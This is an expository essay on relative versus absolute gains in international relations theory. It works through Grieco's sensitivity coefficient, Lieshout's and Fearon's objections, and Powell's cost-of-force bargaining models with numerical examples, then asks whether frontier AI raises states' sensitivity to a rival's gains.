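# When relative gains dominate: the formal conditions and frontier AI

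## What relative gains are and why states might care about them

In international relations, a state's relative gains are what it gets from a deal compared with what another state gets. Suppose two neighbours, A and B, are negotiating a trade agreement that would add 10 billion dollars a year to A's economy and 30 billion to B's. Both would be richer with the agreement, and A's government accepts the figures. A still refuses, because B would gain 20 billion dollars more than A every year, and A's generals worry that B might spend the money on its military.

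A's absolute gain is the 10 billion it gets from the deal, regardless of what B gets. Its relative gain, which is its gain minus B's, is minus 20 billion. A state that cared only about absolute gains would sign, while one that cared only about relative gains would refuse. The second state would also welcome an arrangement that cost it 5 billion a year if B lost 6 billion. Hardly anyone thinks real states care about only one kind of gain, but there is dispute over how much weight they give to relative gains. The political scientist Joseph Grieco called this weight sensitivity, written k, and defined it as the utility a state loses for each unit by which a partner gains more than it does. Relative gains dominate when k is large enough to make a state turn down a deal that would leave it better off in absolute terms.

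### Why a gap might matter

A shopkeeper whose supplier makes three times as much from their dealings has little reason to mind. Courts and police stop the supplier from spending the profit on thugs and taking the shop. States have no such protection. They live under anarchy, which in this literature means the absence of any authority above states that can enforce agreements or prevent the use of force. (The word carries no suggestion of disorder. Two countries that have been at peace for a century still live under anarchy.)

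Kenneth Waltz made this the foundation of *Theory of International Politics* (1979), the central text of neorealism, which explains states' behavior mainly by the distribution of power among them. Waltz argued that insecure states ask who will gain more, and that even large gains for both sides will not make them cooperate as long as each "fears how the other will use its increased capabilities". By this reasoning, A would have no cause to refuse if B could never use its extra 20 billion against A.

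The Open University's online course *China and the USA* gives a second reason, besides security, for states to care about relative gains. A lopsided arrangement can leave one state dependent on another, which may then threaten to cut it off. The course's example is oil, since both China and the United States have long worried about access to supplies. This worry is real, but it supports the case about relative gains less than it seems to, because the state that gains more from a deal usually has more to lose if the deal ends. Fear of dependence can therefore weigh most on the state that gains more, while the security argument explains why the state that gains less would resist the deal.

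A could ask B for compensation. If B handed over 10 billion of its 30, each would end up with 20. This should work fairly often when the gains are money, but less well when they are know-how or military skill, which B cannot easily divide. A might instead ask B to promise never to use its new strength against A. This creates a commitment problem, in which a deal fails because a state that will be stronger later cannot bind itself not to exploit its strength, and under anarchy nobody else can bind it either.

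### The Prisoner's Dilemma and repeated play

Unequal gains and cheating are both obstacles to cooperation. Theorists of the 1980s who studied whether states could cooperate under anarchy concentrated on cheating. Their main tool was the Prisoner's Dilemma, a two-player game in which each player does better by breaking an agreement, whatever the other does, but both do better if both keep it than if both break it. Let "cooperate" mean keeping tariffs low as agreed and "defect" mean raising them. In each cell below, the first number is A's payoff and the second is B's.

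| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. A does better by defecting in either case, and B faces the same choice, so both defect and get 1 each when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. Powell (1994), in *Anarchy in international relations theory*, points out that the single-round game involves no strategic interdependence, because A's best move is the same whatever A believes about B.

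Repetition changes that. Suppose A and B play repeatedly with no known end, and each cooperates until the other defects, then defects for ever. Whether A keeps to the agreement then depends on its discount factor, δ, a number from 0 to 1 that measures how much a state values the next period relative to the present one. With δ at 0.9, a payoff of 3 in the next period is worth 2.7 now.

If A cooperates for ever, its payoffs add up to 3 + 3δ + 3δ² and so on, which comes to 3/(1 − δ). If A cheats, it gets 5 once and then 1 in every later round, which comes to 5 + δ/(1 − δ). A therefore keeps the agreement when

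3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by (1 − δ) gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, and so

δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

The numerator is the one-off bonus from cheating, and the denominator is that bonus plus the 2 units that A loses in each later round once cooperation has collapsed. At δ = 0.9, cooperation is worth 30 and cheating 14, so A cooperates. At δ = 0.3, cooperation is worth about 4.3 and cheating about 5.4, so A cheats and the agreement collapses.

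Two books published in 1984 applied this logic to international politics. Robert Axelrod's *The Evolution of Cooperation* used the repeated game to show how self-interested players can sustain cooperation with no authority over them. Robert Keohane's *After Hegemony* argued that international institutions help states cooperate by making their dealings regular and cheats easier to spot and punish. Keohane's position, neoliberal institutionalism, kept much of Waltz's picture (rational states, no world government) but drew a more hopeful conclusion from it.

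The result has limits even without relative gains. Patience makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it. If each player expects the other to defect in every round, each still does best by always defecting. Cooperation also fails if the players know which round is the last. Miller (2024), in *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point*, runs a three-round version with prison-style payoffs, in which each player loses 15 in total if both always defect and only 3 if both always cooperate. Two rational players who knew the third round was the last would still defect throughout. Nothing deters defection in round three, so both would defect then whatever happened in round two. Cooperating in round two would therefore gain them nothing later, and the same reasoning applies to round one.

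Miller also raises a more serious problem. The repeated game gives the players the same options in every round, but a contest in which one side can eliminate the other is no longer a Prisoner's Dilemma. An eliminated player cannot retaliate in a later round, and the value of 3/(1 − δ) applies only if A survives to receive it.

### Grieco's objection

Grieco's article *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation* (1988) conceded that institutions might deal with cheating but argued that they would not remove the other obstacle to cooperation, states' concern about relative gains. Suppose mutual cooperation in the earlier game now gives A 3 units and B 4.5 in each round, with every other payoff unchanged. Both states are patient, the threat of retaliation works, and nobody cheats. After ten rounds, B has gained 15 units more than A. Better monitoring and longer time horizons would only make the gap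 grow more reliably.

In Grieco's account, states are "defensive positionalists", meaning that their fundamental goal in any relationship is to stop others from improving their relative capabilities. A state will stay out of an arrangement, leave it, or sharply limit its part in it if it believes its partners are gaining more, even if its own absolute gains are large. States are less sensitive to relative gains by allies than by adversaries, though Grieco held that this sensitivity never falls to zero. Powell notes that in 1986 Joanne Gowa had already made the same criticism of Axelrod's use of the repeated game.

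The two schools also disagreed about which agreements states would want. Keohane's reasoning implies that states should want long-lasting agreements, because a cheat has more to lose from retaliation when the future is longer. Grieco's implies that a state unsure who will gain more may prefer an agreement it can leave quickly. Keohane's reasoning also favours having few partners, because they can watch one another closely, whereas Grieco thought more partners might reassure a state, since it could hope to offset a poor bargain with one by a good bargain with another. When a deal in one field also affects another, as when industrial cooperation benefits the military, institutionalists saw larger benefits, while Grieco saw a greater risk of dangerously unequal gains.

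Grieco's rule for refusal is too strong. *Neo-institutional realism* (Lieshout 1992) objects that it ignores what happens to a state that refuses. A state that a powerful enemy is about to destroy will join an alliance even if its ally gains far more, because refusing would be worse. A state may also turn down a deal that favours it over its partner if it prefers things as they are. Lieshout accepted realism's basic assumptions and still found Grieco unduly pessimistic. The objection seems right, and it narrows Grieco's claim. A can act on its worry about B's 30 billion only because A can tolerate having no agreement.

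### From anarchy to conditions

By the end of the 1980s, each side had its own assumption about what states want and could explain the cases that fit it. Two articles published in 1991 examined when a concern for relative gains would actually block cooperation. Duncan Snidal's *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* showed that the concern impedes cooperation most between two states and matters less as the number of states grows. Robert Powell's *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* showed that states with no interest in relative gains for their own sake will still refuse unequal deals if a partner could use its gains to attack them without losing too much in the fighting.

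Powell shifted the argument from what states want to the conditions they face. Miller explains this shift using Powell's comparison with economics. Economists assume that a firm maximises profit whether it has a hundred competitors or none. The firm behaves very differently in the two markets, and economists attribute the difference to the market rather than to the firm's preferences. Realists and institutionalists had instead used much the same simple game, written different preferences into it, and argued over which preferences states really have. Evidence about behaviour could not easily settle that argument.

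In the 1994 review, Powell applied the point to Grieco. A utility function that contains a term for concern about relative gains may be a fair shorthand (a "reduced form") for a longer model in which the threat of force produces that concern. Grieco appeared to claim that every model of state behaviour must contain such a term, but that does not follow. In Powell's view, how much a state cares about relative gains results from its security environment and so needs to be explained. Anarchy alone cannot explain it because, as Miller observes, anarchy is constant, whereas states accept lopsided deals in some years and with some partners and refuse them in others.

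Miller would go further and drop the distinction between absolute and relative gains. Drawing heavily on the political scientist R. Harrison Wagner, Miller argues that anything worth fighting over can be divided, and that a larger share for one side means a smaller share for the other, so all gains are relative. Miller's example is the 1993 agreement between China and India on their disputed border, which reaffirmed the status quo China had largely imposed after their 1962 war. Measured against everything India wanted, the agreement was a loss, and any goodwill that followed was an additional benefit.

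That describes a border well, but not the trade agreement between A and B, because the 40 billion dollars a year that the two would share exists only if they sign. The distinction is still useful for such deals, which are the ones at issue when people ask whether fear of a rival destroys value that both sides could have had. Only the part of Miller's complaint that comes from Powell holds, which is that it is better to ask under what conditions the gap in gains determines what states do than to ask whether states pursue absolute or relative gains.

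The question of when relative gains dominate has become pressing for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Some governments and analysts fear that whoever leads in building these systems could obtain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals, whatever they do. Such a lead would undermine the argument that repeated play sustains cooperation, because a dominated state can no longer punish anyone. It would also give even a state that doesn't care about relative gains for their own sake a reason to refuse a deal that helped its rival more. But this fear could be misplaced. AI might leave war about as costly as it is now, or leads in AI might be too short-lived to exploit. Under the models of 1991, states would then have much less reason to turn down a profitable bargain. We therefore need to establish which conditions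 make relative gains dominate and whether frontier AI meets them.

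## Grieco's coefficient of sensitivity to gaps

Grieco expressed the worry about a partner's larger gains as a formula. A state's utility from a deal, U, is

U = V − k(W − V),

where V is the state's own payoff, W is its partner's, and k is its sensitivity to gaps. At k = 0 the second term disappears and the state cares only about what it gets. At k = 1, each unit by which the partner gains more cancels one unit of the state's own payoff.

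Lieshout applied the formula to a state that expects 25 units from a deal while its partner expects 60, a gap of 35. With k at 0.7, the state's utility is 25 − 0.7 × 35 = 0.5, so it barely accepts. With k at 1, its utility is 25 − 35 = −10, so it refuses. If refusing is worth zero, the state switches from accepting to refusing at k = V/(W − V), which is 25/35 or about 0.71 here. For the trade agreement worth 10 billion dollars a year to A and 30 billion to B, A's threshold is 0.5.

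Put another way, a state accepts when its payoff is at least k/(1 + k) of its partner's. At k = 1 it wants at least half of what the partner gets, and at k = 3 at least three quarters. The size of the deal makes no difference, so a state that refuses 10 billion because its partner would get 30 billion must also refuse 1,000 billion if its partner would get 3,000 billion. This follows from the assumption that utility is linear, and it is hard to believe of a poor country's government.

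### The defensive positionalist

Grieco meant the formula to describe his "defensive positionalist" state. In the notes to *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988), he distinguished this state from more aggressive ones. Oran Young had read realists as saying that states are "status maximizers", each trying to reach the highest rank it can. Gowa, using Michael Taylor's term "negative altruism", had suggested that a state may value any increase in its lead over another. Grieco replied that some states may behave like this, but that all states fear others getting ahead. He drew on Waltz, who thought uncertainty about a partner's future actions was enough to hinder cooperation, even if neither side meant harm now.

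The formula describes a greedier state than the one in Grieco's prose, because k multiplies leads as well as deficits. At k = 1, a state would give up 5 units to make its partner lose 11 (−5 + 6 = 1), which a defensive state has no reason to do. Grieco knew that his formula rewarded leads, though he thought the penalty for falling behind mattered more. A formula closer to his prose would subtract k(W − V) from V only when the partner gains more.

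### What raises and lowers k

In Grieco's account, k differs from one relationship to another. It is lowest in what the political scientist Karl Deutsch called a pluralistic security community, a group of countries with separate governments and real assurance that they will not fight each other. It rises as a relationship comes closer to war. Grieco's 1988 article gives k a higher value when:

- the partner is a long-term adversary rather than a long-time ally;
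- the issue concerns security rather than economic well-being;
- the state's relative power has been falling rather than rising;
- states can easily turn payoffs into capabilities in the same field;
- states can readily carry those capabilities, and the influence that comes with them, into other fields.

In a companion article published the same year in the *Journal of Politics*, Grieco explores such influences using an amended Prisoner's Dilemma.

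Grieco's institutionalist opponents thought k was usually zero. Keohane expected relative gains to obstruct cooperation only when states competed for "positional goods" such as status, and Charles Lipson expected states to be sensitive to relative gains only in security relationships. Grieco therefore looked for evidence in trade among rich, friendly countries, where his own theory predicted the least sensitivity.

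One case he cites is Norway and Sweden, which are among Deutsch's examples of countries that no longer expect to fight each other. Norway opposed Scandinavian trade cooperation during the 1950s and much of the 1960s, then supported it once it worried less about getting a satisfactory share of the gains. This suggests that k can be above zero between close friends. It is weaker evidence that fear of force explains k, since a government protecting its factories would behave much like one that feared invasion.

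Sweden also offered to provide most of the money for a Nordic development bank, which would largely support Norwegian industry. Such side payments are very effective in Grieco's formula because each unit the partner hands over raises V by one and narrows the gap by two, adding 1 + 2k to the state's utility. In Lieshout's example at k = 1, the partner would need to hand over only 3.3 of its 60 units to make the deal acceptable. Even a state with an enormous k would sign once the two shares were equal. So when states can divide the gains freely, a high k affects the terms of a deal more than the likelihood of reaching one.

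Grieco softened his position in his 1990 book, *Cooperation among Nations*. Lieshout notes that the book puts k above zero in "virtually all" relationships rather than in every one, with an exception for allies facing "clear, immediate threats".

### Sensitivity in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma

The calculation below is not Grieco's. It applies his formula to the repeated tariff game described earlier. Equal payoffs leave no gap, so mutual cooperation is still worth 3 and mutual defection 1. Cheating is now worth 5 + 5k, because the cheat also values its lead of 5 units. A state therefore keeps the agreement when

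δ ≥ (5 + 5k − 3)/(5 + 5k − 1) = (2 + 5k)/(4 + 5k).

The table also covers the unequal version of the game, in which mutual cooperation gives A 3 units and B 4.5. Cooperation is then worth only 3 − 1.5k to A, and A's condition becomes δ ≥ (2 + 6.5k)/(4 + 5k).

| Sensitivity (k) | Discount factor A needs, equal gains | Discount factor A needs, B gains more |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
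| 1 | 0.78 | 0.94 |
| 3 | 0.89 | none is high enough |

A sufficiently patient state will cooperate at any k when gains are equal, because the required discount factor stays below 1, but when gains are unequal, no amount of patience makes A cooperate once k exceeds 4/3. Above that threshold, mutual cooperation is worth less to A than the 1 it gets from mutual defection, so the threat to end cooperation does not deter A from defecting.

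A higher k also makes slow detection more dangerous. Suppose the gains are equal, each round lasts a year, δ is 0.9, and a cheat keeps collecting its 5 units until its partner notices. At k = 0, the agreement survives even if the partner takes six years to notice. At k = 1, the partner must notice within two years, and at k = 3, within one. In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, Fearon (1998) builds the same kind of delay into a model of enforcement and derives a condition of the same form.

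Fearon's main result is that a long future makes an agreement easier to enforce but can make it harder to reach. States must first agree on terms, and the more they value the future, the more reason each has to hold out for better ones. So when a high k requires more patience, the states patient enough to keep an agreement may also bargain longest over it.

Much of the effect in the table comes from the part of Grieco's formula that rewards a state for being ahead. If a state loses utility when it falls behind but gains none from being ahead, cheating is worth 5 at every k. The required discount factor then stays at 0.5 when gains are equal, but when they are unequal it still rises with k, reaching 0.88 at k = 1, and above k = 4/3 no amount of patience sustains cooperation. Such a defensive positionalist therefore has no extra temptation to cheat on an agreement with equal gains, but has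 difficulty with unequal ones. This fits Grieco's original claim, that relative gains are an obstacle separate from cheating, better than his own formula does.

### Lieshout's objections

Lieshout's complaint that Grieco ignores what happens if a state refuses also applies to the formula. A state should compare its utility from the deal with its utility without it, which need not be zero. Suppose A turns down the deal worth 25 to it and 60 to B, and B then finds another partner and gains 50 anyway. At k = 1, refusing leaves A with 0 − 50 = −50, while signing would have given it −10. A should sign, however sensitive it is to gaps, because the deal adds 25 to A's position and only 10 to B's. Refusing makes sense for a sensitive state only if it prevents the rival from getting the gains elsewhere.

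Lieshout's other criticism is that the formula conflicts with Grieco's stated rule. Grieco says a state declines whenever it believes its partner will gain more, but under the formula it accepts 25 against the partner's 60 when k = 0.7. It also accepts 25 against 26 unless k is above 25. Grieco introduced k to show how much harder cooperation is for realist states, but the formula permits deals that his rule forbids. Lieshout finds the conflict at values of k up to 1 and, when the gap is small, at higher values too, unless k is large enough to cancel the effect. At k = 3, for instance, a state would still accept 50 against 60.

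Lieshout is right that the rule and the formula conflict, but the rule should be dropped. No government could follow it, since one partner or the other nearly always gains a little more. Grieco himself seems to have moved this way. In his 1990 book, a state declines to cooperate when gaps will "substantially" favour its partners, which is much closer to the formula. His exception for allies under immediate threat also partly answers the point about refusal, though it covers only the most extreme case.

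Lieshout proposed a replacement in which a state's utility is a weighted average of its own payoff and the difference between the payoffs. When a deal's outcome is certain, this is essentially Grieco's formula, because dividing that formula by 1 + k gives the same weighted average, with a weight of 1/(1 + k) on the state's own payoff and k/(1 + k) on the difference. Lieshout's main contribution is an account of what changes the weights. He expects states to be more sensitive to gaps when they are close in power, near each other (geographically or politically), and unable to predict each other's behaviour. He expects them to become less sensitive as they specialise within a stable arrangement and come to depend on it.

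### Zero-sum states and divisible gains

If A and B each care only about their lead over the other, any outcome that is better for one is worse for the other. A concern for relative gains this extreme can't explain why they fail to reach an agreement that both want, because no such agreement exists.

This refutes the claim, which critics sometimes attribute to realists, that states seek only relative gains, but not Grieco's formula, in which a state's own payoff always counts for something. If A and B have the same k, the terms in k cancel when their utilities are added, leaving V + W. A and B can still increase this total, and they can still lose by failing to agree.

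The objection in Fearon's 1998 article is harder to answer. He argues that relative gains block a worthwhile deal only if the states cannot promise not to exploit the advantage it brings and also cannot divide the gains in a way that preserves their present bargaining power. Realists had not explained when that second condition holds. Grieco had argued, in a 1993 reply that Fearon quotes, that states do sometimes receive unequal gains and that it is "implausible" to expect bargaining to settle the matter routinely. That is fair, but it leaves open which gains are hard to divide. Fearon suggests one possibility, that risk-averse states unsure who will gain more might prefer no deal to any division on offer.

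### Whether AI raises k

The formula's main weakness is that k is an assumption. Suppose A refuses a deal that offers it 25 and its partner 60. An observer might conclude that A's k is above 0.71, but A's government may simply have given in to an industry that feared competition. Explaining the refusal by the high k would then be circular, because the refusal is itself the evidence for that k. Powell addressed this problem by deriving the concern for relative gains from the cost of using force. In *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (1993), a published exchange with Powell and Snidal, Grieco called Powell's model constructive but objected that it ignored other important sources of sensitivity.

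Whether frontier AI raises k therefore depends on those sources and cannot be determined from the formula alone. Grieco drew up his list with trade and defence in mind, so applying it to AI requires judgement.

Of the factors on Grieco's list, AI has the least effect on whether the partner is an ally or an adversary. The United States and China distrusted each other before frontier AI existed, so k would be high for that pair even without it. For the United States and Britain, k would be low, and there is no obvious reason why AI would change that.

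Frontier AI plausibly blurs the line between security and economic well-being. A system that writes commercial software can also look for weaknesses in another country's networks, so a deal to share it is hard to treat as purely economic. The strongest argument for a higher k is that AI capabilities carry over easily into other fields. While an advantage in textiles is of little use against a rival's navy, a general-purpose system could help with weapons design, intelligence and finance all at once.

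Gains in AI may also turn readily into further AI capability, since developers can use one system to help build the next. But if W already includes everything the partner will later build with what it gets from the deal, this compounding has already widened the gap, and raising k as well would count it twice.

The effect of changing relative power is less clear. If AI makes one state fall behind, Grieco's list implies that its k will rise, while the leader's may fall. Lieshout's account implies that both states would become less sensitive as the distance between them grew, because sensitivity is greatest between near equals. The two accounts disagree about the state that is falling behind, which is also the one most likely to refuse a deal. AI could also make a rival's future behaviour harder to predict, which in Lieshout's account raises sensitivity. But advanced chip production depends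 on specialised firms in several countries, and he would expect this dependence to lower sensitivity if the arrangement remained stable.

The list contains more reasons to expect AI to raise k than to lower it, but no estimates of how large each effect would be. A would still be willing to sign the trade agreement with B if k rose from 0.2 to 0.4, but would refuse if k rose from 0.4 to 0.6.

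## Powell's condition on the cost of using force

Grieco assumed a value for k. *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (Powell, 1991) instead models states that care only about their absolute gains but, unlike the players in the tariff game, can attack.

That option is enough to make A wary of the trade agreement with B. If A signs, B can spend some of its extra money on its army, which improves its chance of winning a war. If fighting costs B little, B can then attack A, or threaten to, and take part of what A already had. A therefore compares its own gain of 10 billion dollars a year with what it expects to lose later, and it may refuse to sign. A cares about B's larger gain only because of those expected losses, though to an observer it will seem to mind the larger gain for its own sake.

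Now suppose that fighting would cost B more than it could hope to win. B's army is still stronger than it would have been without the agreement, but B has no reason to use it and A has no reason to believe a threat, so A signs. A's preferences and the gap are the same in both cases, and only the cost of fighting has changed.

Powell could therefore treat many of the differences between realism and institutionalism as special cases of one model. States behave roughly as realists expect when the cost of using force is low, and roughly as institutionalists expect when it is high.

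### When a lead is usable

How low the cost of using force must be depends on how much a lead is worth in war. The arithmetic below is a simplified illustration of Powell's idea, not the game he published.

Suppose A and B each hold half of something worth 1 in total, such as a disputed province. B leads A by a gap g, measured in the same units. If they fight, the winner takes everything and each side pays c, the cost of force as a share of everything at stake. B wins with probability 1/2 + λg, where λ is the conversion rate, or how much a given gap raises the leader's chance of winning a war. B's expected payoff from war is therefore

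1/2 + λg − c.

B already has 1/2, so it can use its lead only if λg is greater than c. If λ is 0.5 and g is 0.2, B wins a war with probability 0.6. If c is 0.05, war is worth 0.55 to B, which is more than it has. If c is 0.1, war is worth 0.5, so B gains nothing by fighting.

The two sides need not actually fight. When c is 0.05, A can offer B 0.55 of the province and keep 0.45. B does no better by fighting, and A does much worse, since war would leave it with 0.4 − 0.05 = 0.35. So if A makes the offer, it concedes λg − c, here 0.05. Dividing this by the gap gives A's loss for each unit by which B leads, which is what Grieco meant by k:

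k = λ − c/g when λg is greater than c, and k = 0 otherwise.

Suppose next that the gap comes from a deal that would give A 0.02 and B 0.22. The table shows A's choice at different costs of force, with λ still at 0.5.

| Cost of force (c) | What A later concedes | Implied k | A's net gain from the deal | A's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.50 | −0.08 | refuse |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.25 | −0.03 | refuse |
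| 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0 | indifferent |
| 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0.02 | sign |
| 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 0.02 | sign |

Between c = 0.08 and c = 0.10, B's lead is usable but A signs anyway, because the deal is worth more to A than the concession it will have to make. Relative gains dominate only when λg − c is greater than A's own gain from the deal, so a usable lead is necessary but not sufficient.

If c is above 1/2, no lead matters. B's probability of winning cannot exceed 1, so λg cannot exceed 1/2, and B would not fight for A's half even if it were certain to win. The size of c depends on the stakes as well as the weapons. A war that kills ten thousand soldiers costs far more than an uninhabited island is worth, but perhaps much less than half of what a state stands to lose when its survival is threatened.

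### How this k differs from Grieco's

Grieco's k is the same for every gap, but here k is zero for small gaps and rises with larger ones. With λ at 0.5 and c at 0.05, A ignores any gap up to 0.1. Its k is 0.25 at a gap of 0.2 and 0.4 at a gap of 0.5, and it stays below λ however large the gap. This fits Grieco's later wording, that states decline when gaps "substantially" favour their partners, and avoids the puzzling case of a state that would reject 25 because its partner gets 26.

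It also makes the size of a deal matter, which it doesn't in Grieco's linear formula. This shows when B still gains eleven times as much as A and only the scale changes. If A's gain is below 0.0125, A signs, because the gap is too small to hurt it much. If A's gain is above 0.45, it also signs, because the most it can lose is 0.45, its half of the province less B's cost of fighting. It refuses everything in between. So a poor country might accept small and enormous lopsided deals from a partner but refuse medium-sized ones.

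B values its lead too, because whatever A concedes goes to B. A lead also raises a state's utility in Grieco's formula, but in the illustration B can value its lead without wanting status or conquest. B may sign the deal without intending to use it against A, and still think ten years later that its share of the province is small for a state of its strength.

But the concession is a transfer, so it doesn't reduce the two states' total gain from the deal, which is still 0.24. At c = 0.05, A is 0.03 short of accepting. B could make this up by handing over 0.015 of its 0.22, since each unit handed over also narrows the gap. Powell's condition therefore shows when A has something to fear, but not why B can't compensate A for the risk. For a deal to fail, the states must also be unable to divide the gains in a way that preserves their present bargaining power, which is Fearon's other requirement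 from 1998.

The figures also depend on who makes the offer. If B can make a single demand and attack when A rejects it, A will accept anything that leaves it no worse off than war would. At c = 0.05, B can then take 0.15 instead of 0.05, which makes k 0.75. The threshold stays at c = 0.1, because B's threat is still not credible at or above that value. As c rises toward the threshold, the amount B can take approaches 0.2, so A's sensitivity rises almost to 1 and then drops to zero at the threshold, rather than fading gradually. Real bargaining presumably falls somewhere between the two cases, so the threshold is a more robust result than any particular value of k.

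Whether B can use its lead depends only on B's cost of fighting. A's losses affect how much B can extract, but they do not deter B. So the question about advanced AI is whether it lowers the leading state's cost of using force.

### The distance between the status quo and power

The illustration began with an equal division. In *Stability and the Distribution of Power*, Powell (1996) used a bargaining game that allows any existing division to study how the balance of power affects the chance of war.

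Two states, S1 and S2, are negotiating over territory. S1 proposes a division. S2 can accept it, attack, or reject it and make a counteroffer, and S1 then has the same three choices. The states alternate offers until one accepts or attacks, which may never happen. Powell took this structure from a 1982 model by the economist Ariel Rubinstein, in which two people bargain over a pie, and added the option of using force.

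While the talks continue, S1 keeps its share q and S2 keeps 1 − q. If they agree, each receives its new share in every later period. If they fight, one side wins everything. Both states know the probability p that S1 wins, and fighting costs S1 c₁ and S2 c₂. Holding all the territory is worth 1 and holding none is worth 0, so war is worth p − c₁ per period to S1 and 1 − p − c₂ to S2.

If each state values every extra bit of territory equally, S1 prefers war to the status quo when p − c₁ is greater than q. S2 prefers war when 1 − p − c₂ is greater than 1 − q, or in other words when q is greater than p + c₂. Neither wants to fight as long as

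p − c₁ ≤ q ≤ p + c₂.

When q is 1/2 and p is 1/2 + λg, S1's half of this condition is the threshold from the illustration, λg ≤ c. Here λg is the gap between what the leader has and what its power could win, and the cost of force, c, is the largest gap the leader will tolerate.

An existing inequality is therefore not dangerous in itself. If S1 would win a war with probability 0.8 and already holds 0.8 of the territory, it gains nothing by fighting if war has any cost. An even balance of power can be more dangerous. If S1 holds 0.8 and the two states become equally strong, S2 holds only 0.2 but can expect 0.5 − c₂ from war, so it gains by fighting whenever c₂ is below 0.3. S1 then has reason to refuse a deal that helps S2 catch up, even though the deal would not make S2 stronger than S1.

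This result went against two older schools of thought. Balance-of-power theorists held that war is least likely when power is evenly distributed, because each state restrains the other's demands. Preponderance-of-power theorists held that it is least likely when one state is much stronger, because the strong state can get what it wants without fighting and the weak one would be foolish to fight. Powell observed that a single shift in power produces both effects. As S2 weakens, it becomes more willing to accept any given demand, but S1 also demands more. In the 1996 model, the probability of war is zero when the status quo is close to the distribution of power, and generally rises as the gap between them grows.

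The historical studies that Powell reviewed reached conflicting results. Some found that an even balance of power was safer, others that a preponderance was. One found that the safer distribution changed between the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, and two found no significant relationship between the distribution of power and war. If Powell is right, a study that measures power but not the existing division of benefits will mix safe inequalities with dangerous ones, so contradictory results are to be expected.

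In the model, later lopsided deals can be harder to accept than the first. At c = 0.05, A gives up 0.05 after a gap of 0.2 opens, leaving B with 0.55, exactly what war would be worth to it. If another deal widens the gap by 0.1, war becomes worth 0.6 to B, and A must concede a further 0.05. All of the new gap counts against A at the rate λ, because the first gap has already offset the cost of fighting that protected A.

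### What makes force cheap or dear

Powell's c₁ is a cost that S1 bears in every period after the war. Much of the damage in a real war comes at once, so a one-time cost C has to be converted to its per-period equivalent, C(1 − δ), where δ is the discount factor. Suppose the province yields 1 a year and a war would cost B half a year's yield. At δ = 0.8, that cost is equivalent to 0.1 a year, and B's lead in the example is useless. At δ = 0.9, it is equivalent to only 0.05, and the same lead becomes usable. Patience helped states cooperate in the tariff game, but it can hinder cooperation when force is available, because a patient state gives more weight to the lasting gains from a war relative to its immediate cost.

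B's neighbour is safer if B is averse to risk. Powell allows each additional piece of territory to be worth less to a state than the one before. If B values a share x at the square root of x, its half of the province is worth about 0.71 to it, while a 0.6 chance of winning everything is worth 0.6, so B would not fight even if using force had no cost. Risk aversion thus affects a government's behaviour in the same way as a higher cost of using force, and recklessness has the opposite effect.

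In the 1996 game, which side attacks first makes no difference. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* reports that Powell's 1994 review linked the concern for relative gains to the offence-defence balance, which is how much easier it is to attack than to defend. The illustration can include this if striking first raises a side's chance of winning by 0.08. Two equally strong states with c at 0.05 then each expect 0.5 + 0.08 − 0.05 = 0.53 from attacking first. Together they expect 1.06, but there is only 1 to divide, so no division satisfies both. A trade agreement with equal gains would not help, because the danger comes from the advantage of striking first rather than from a gap between the states.

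States usually don't know each other's costs either. Powell shows that if both states in the 1996 game know everything, then whatever the distribution of power, bargaining never ends in war, because the side that would lose by fighting offers enough to prevent it. War becomes possible when each state is unsure how willing the other is to fight.

Suppose A thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that B's cost is 0.02 and a 70 per cent chance that it is 0.08, with λg still at 0.1. A can concede 0.08, which satisfies B in either case and leaves A with 0.42. Or it can concede only 0.02. A then keeps 0.48 if B's cost is high, but if B's cost is low there is a war, which is worth 0.35 to A if A's own cost is 0.05. On average the smaller offer is worth 0.7 × 0.48 + 0.3 × 0.35, or 0.441. This is more than 0.42, so A makes the smaller offer and accepts a 30 per cent chance of war.

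Uncertainty also makes A more sensitive to the gap. A's expected loss is now 0.059 and k is about 0.3, compared with 0.038 and about 0.19 if A could learn B's cost before making its offer. The uncertainty therefore gives A more reason to refuse the deal that opened the gap, even though B's average cost of fighting is no lower. An inspection regime, or anything else that reveals more about a rival's costs, could lower k without changing the balance of power.

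Powell names two main limits to the 1996 model. It includes only two states, so it leaves out the coalitions that might form to stop an aggressor, and it holds the distribution of power fixed. The second limit matters more for relative gains, because the worry is that a deal will change p. The model describes the bargaining after that change, and the 1991 argument covers the earlier step, in which a state foresees this bargaining and refuses the deal. The illustration joins the two by assuming that each unit of lead adds the same amount, λ, to the leader's chance of winning, though in practice a lead might add little to that chance until it reaches a certain size.

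### How low arms can fall

States can also choose how much power to have. In Fearon's 2018 article *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy*, two states decide in each period how much to arm and whether to attack. Both benefit if they cooperate to spend less on weapons, but neither can cut its arms so far that the other would gain by mobilising and attacking.

A calculation, again not Fearon's, shows how the cost of force sets this floor. Suppose a state's chance of winning equals its share of the two sides' weapons, and either side could build 5 extra units before the other noticed. If both begin with 10 units, a side that cheats has 15 of the 25 units and wins with probability 0.6, which is 0.1 better than even odds. If both begin with 2, it has 7 of the 9 units and wins with probability 0.78, which is 0.28 better. The same secret build-up is therefore far more dangerous when both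 states are lightly armed.

If war costs 0.2 of everything at stake, each side needs at least 3.75 units of arms to make cheating unprofitable. If the cost falls to 0.1, each needs at least 10. Halving the cost of force therefore multiplies the lowest safe level of arms by more than two and a half, even if neither state's intentions change. If the cost of war falls, an arms agreement that was safe before may have to allow more weapons.

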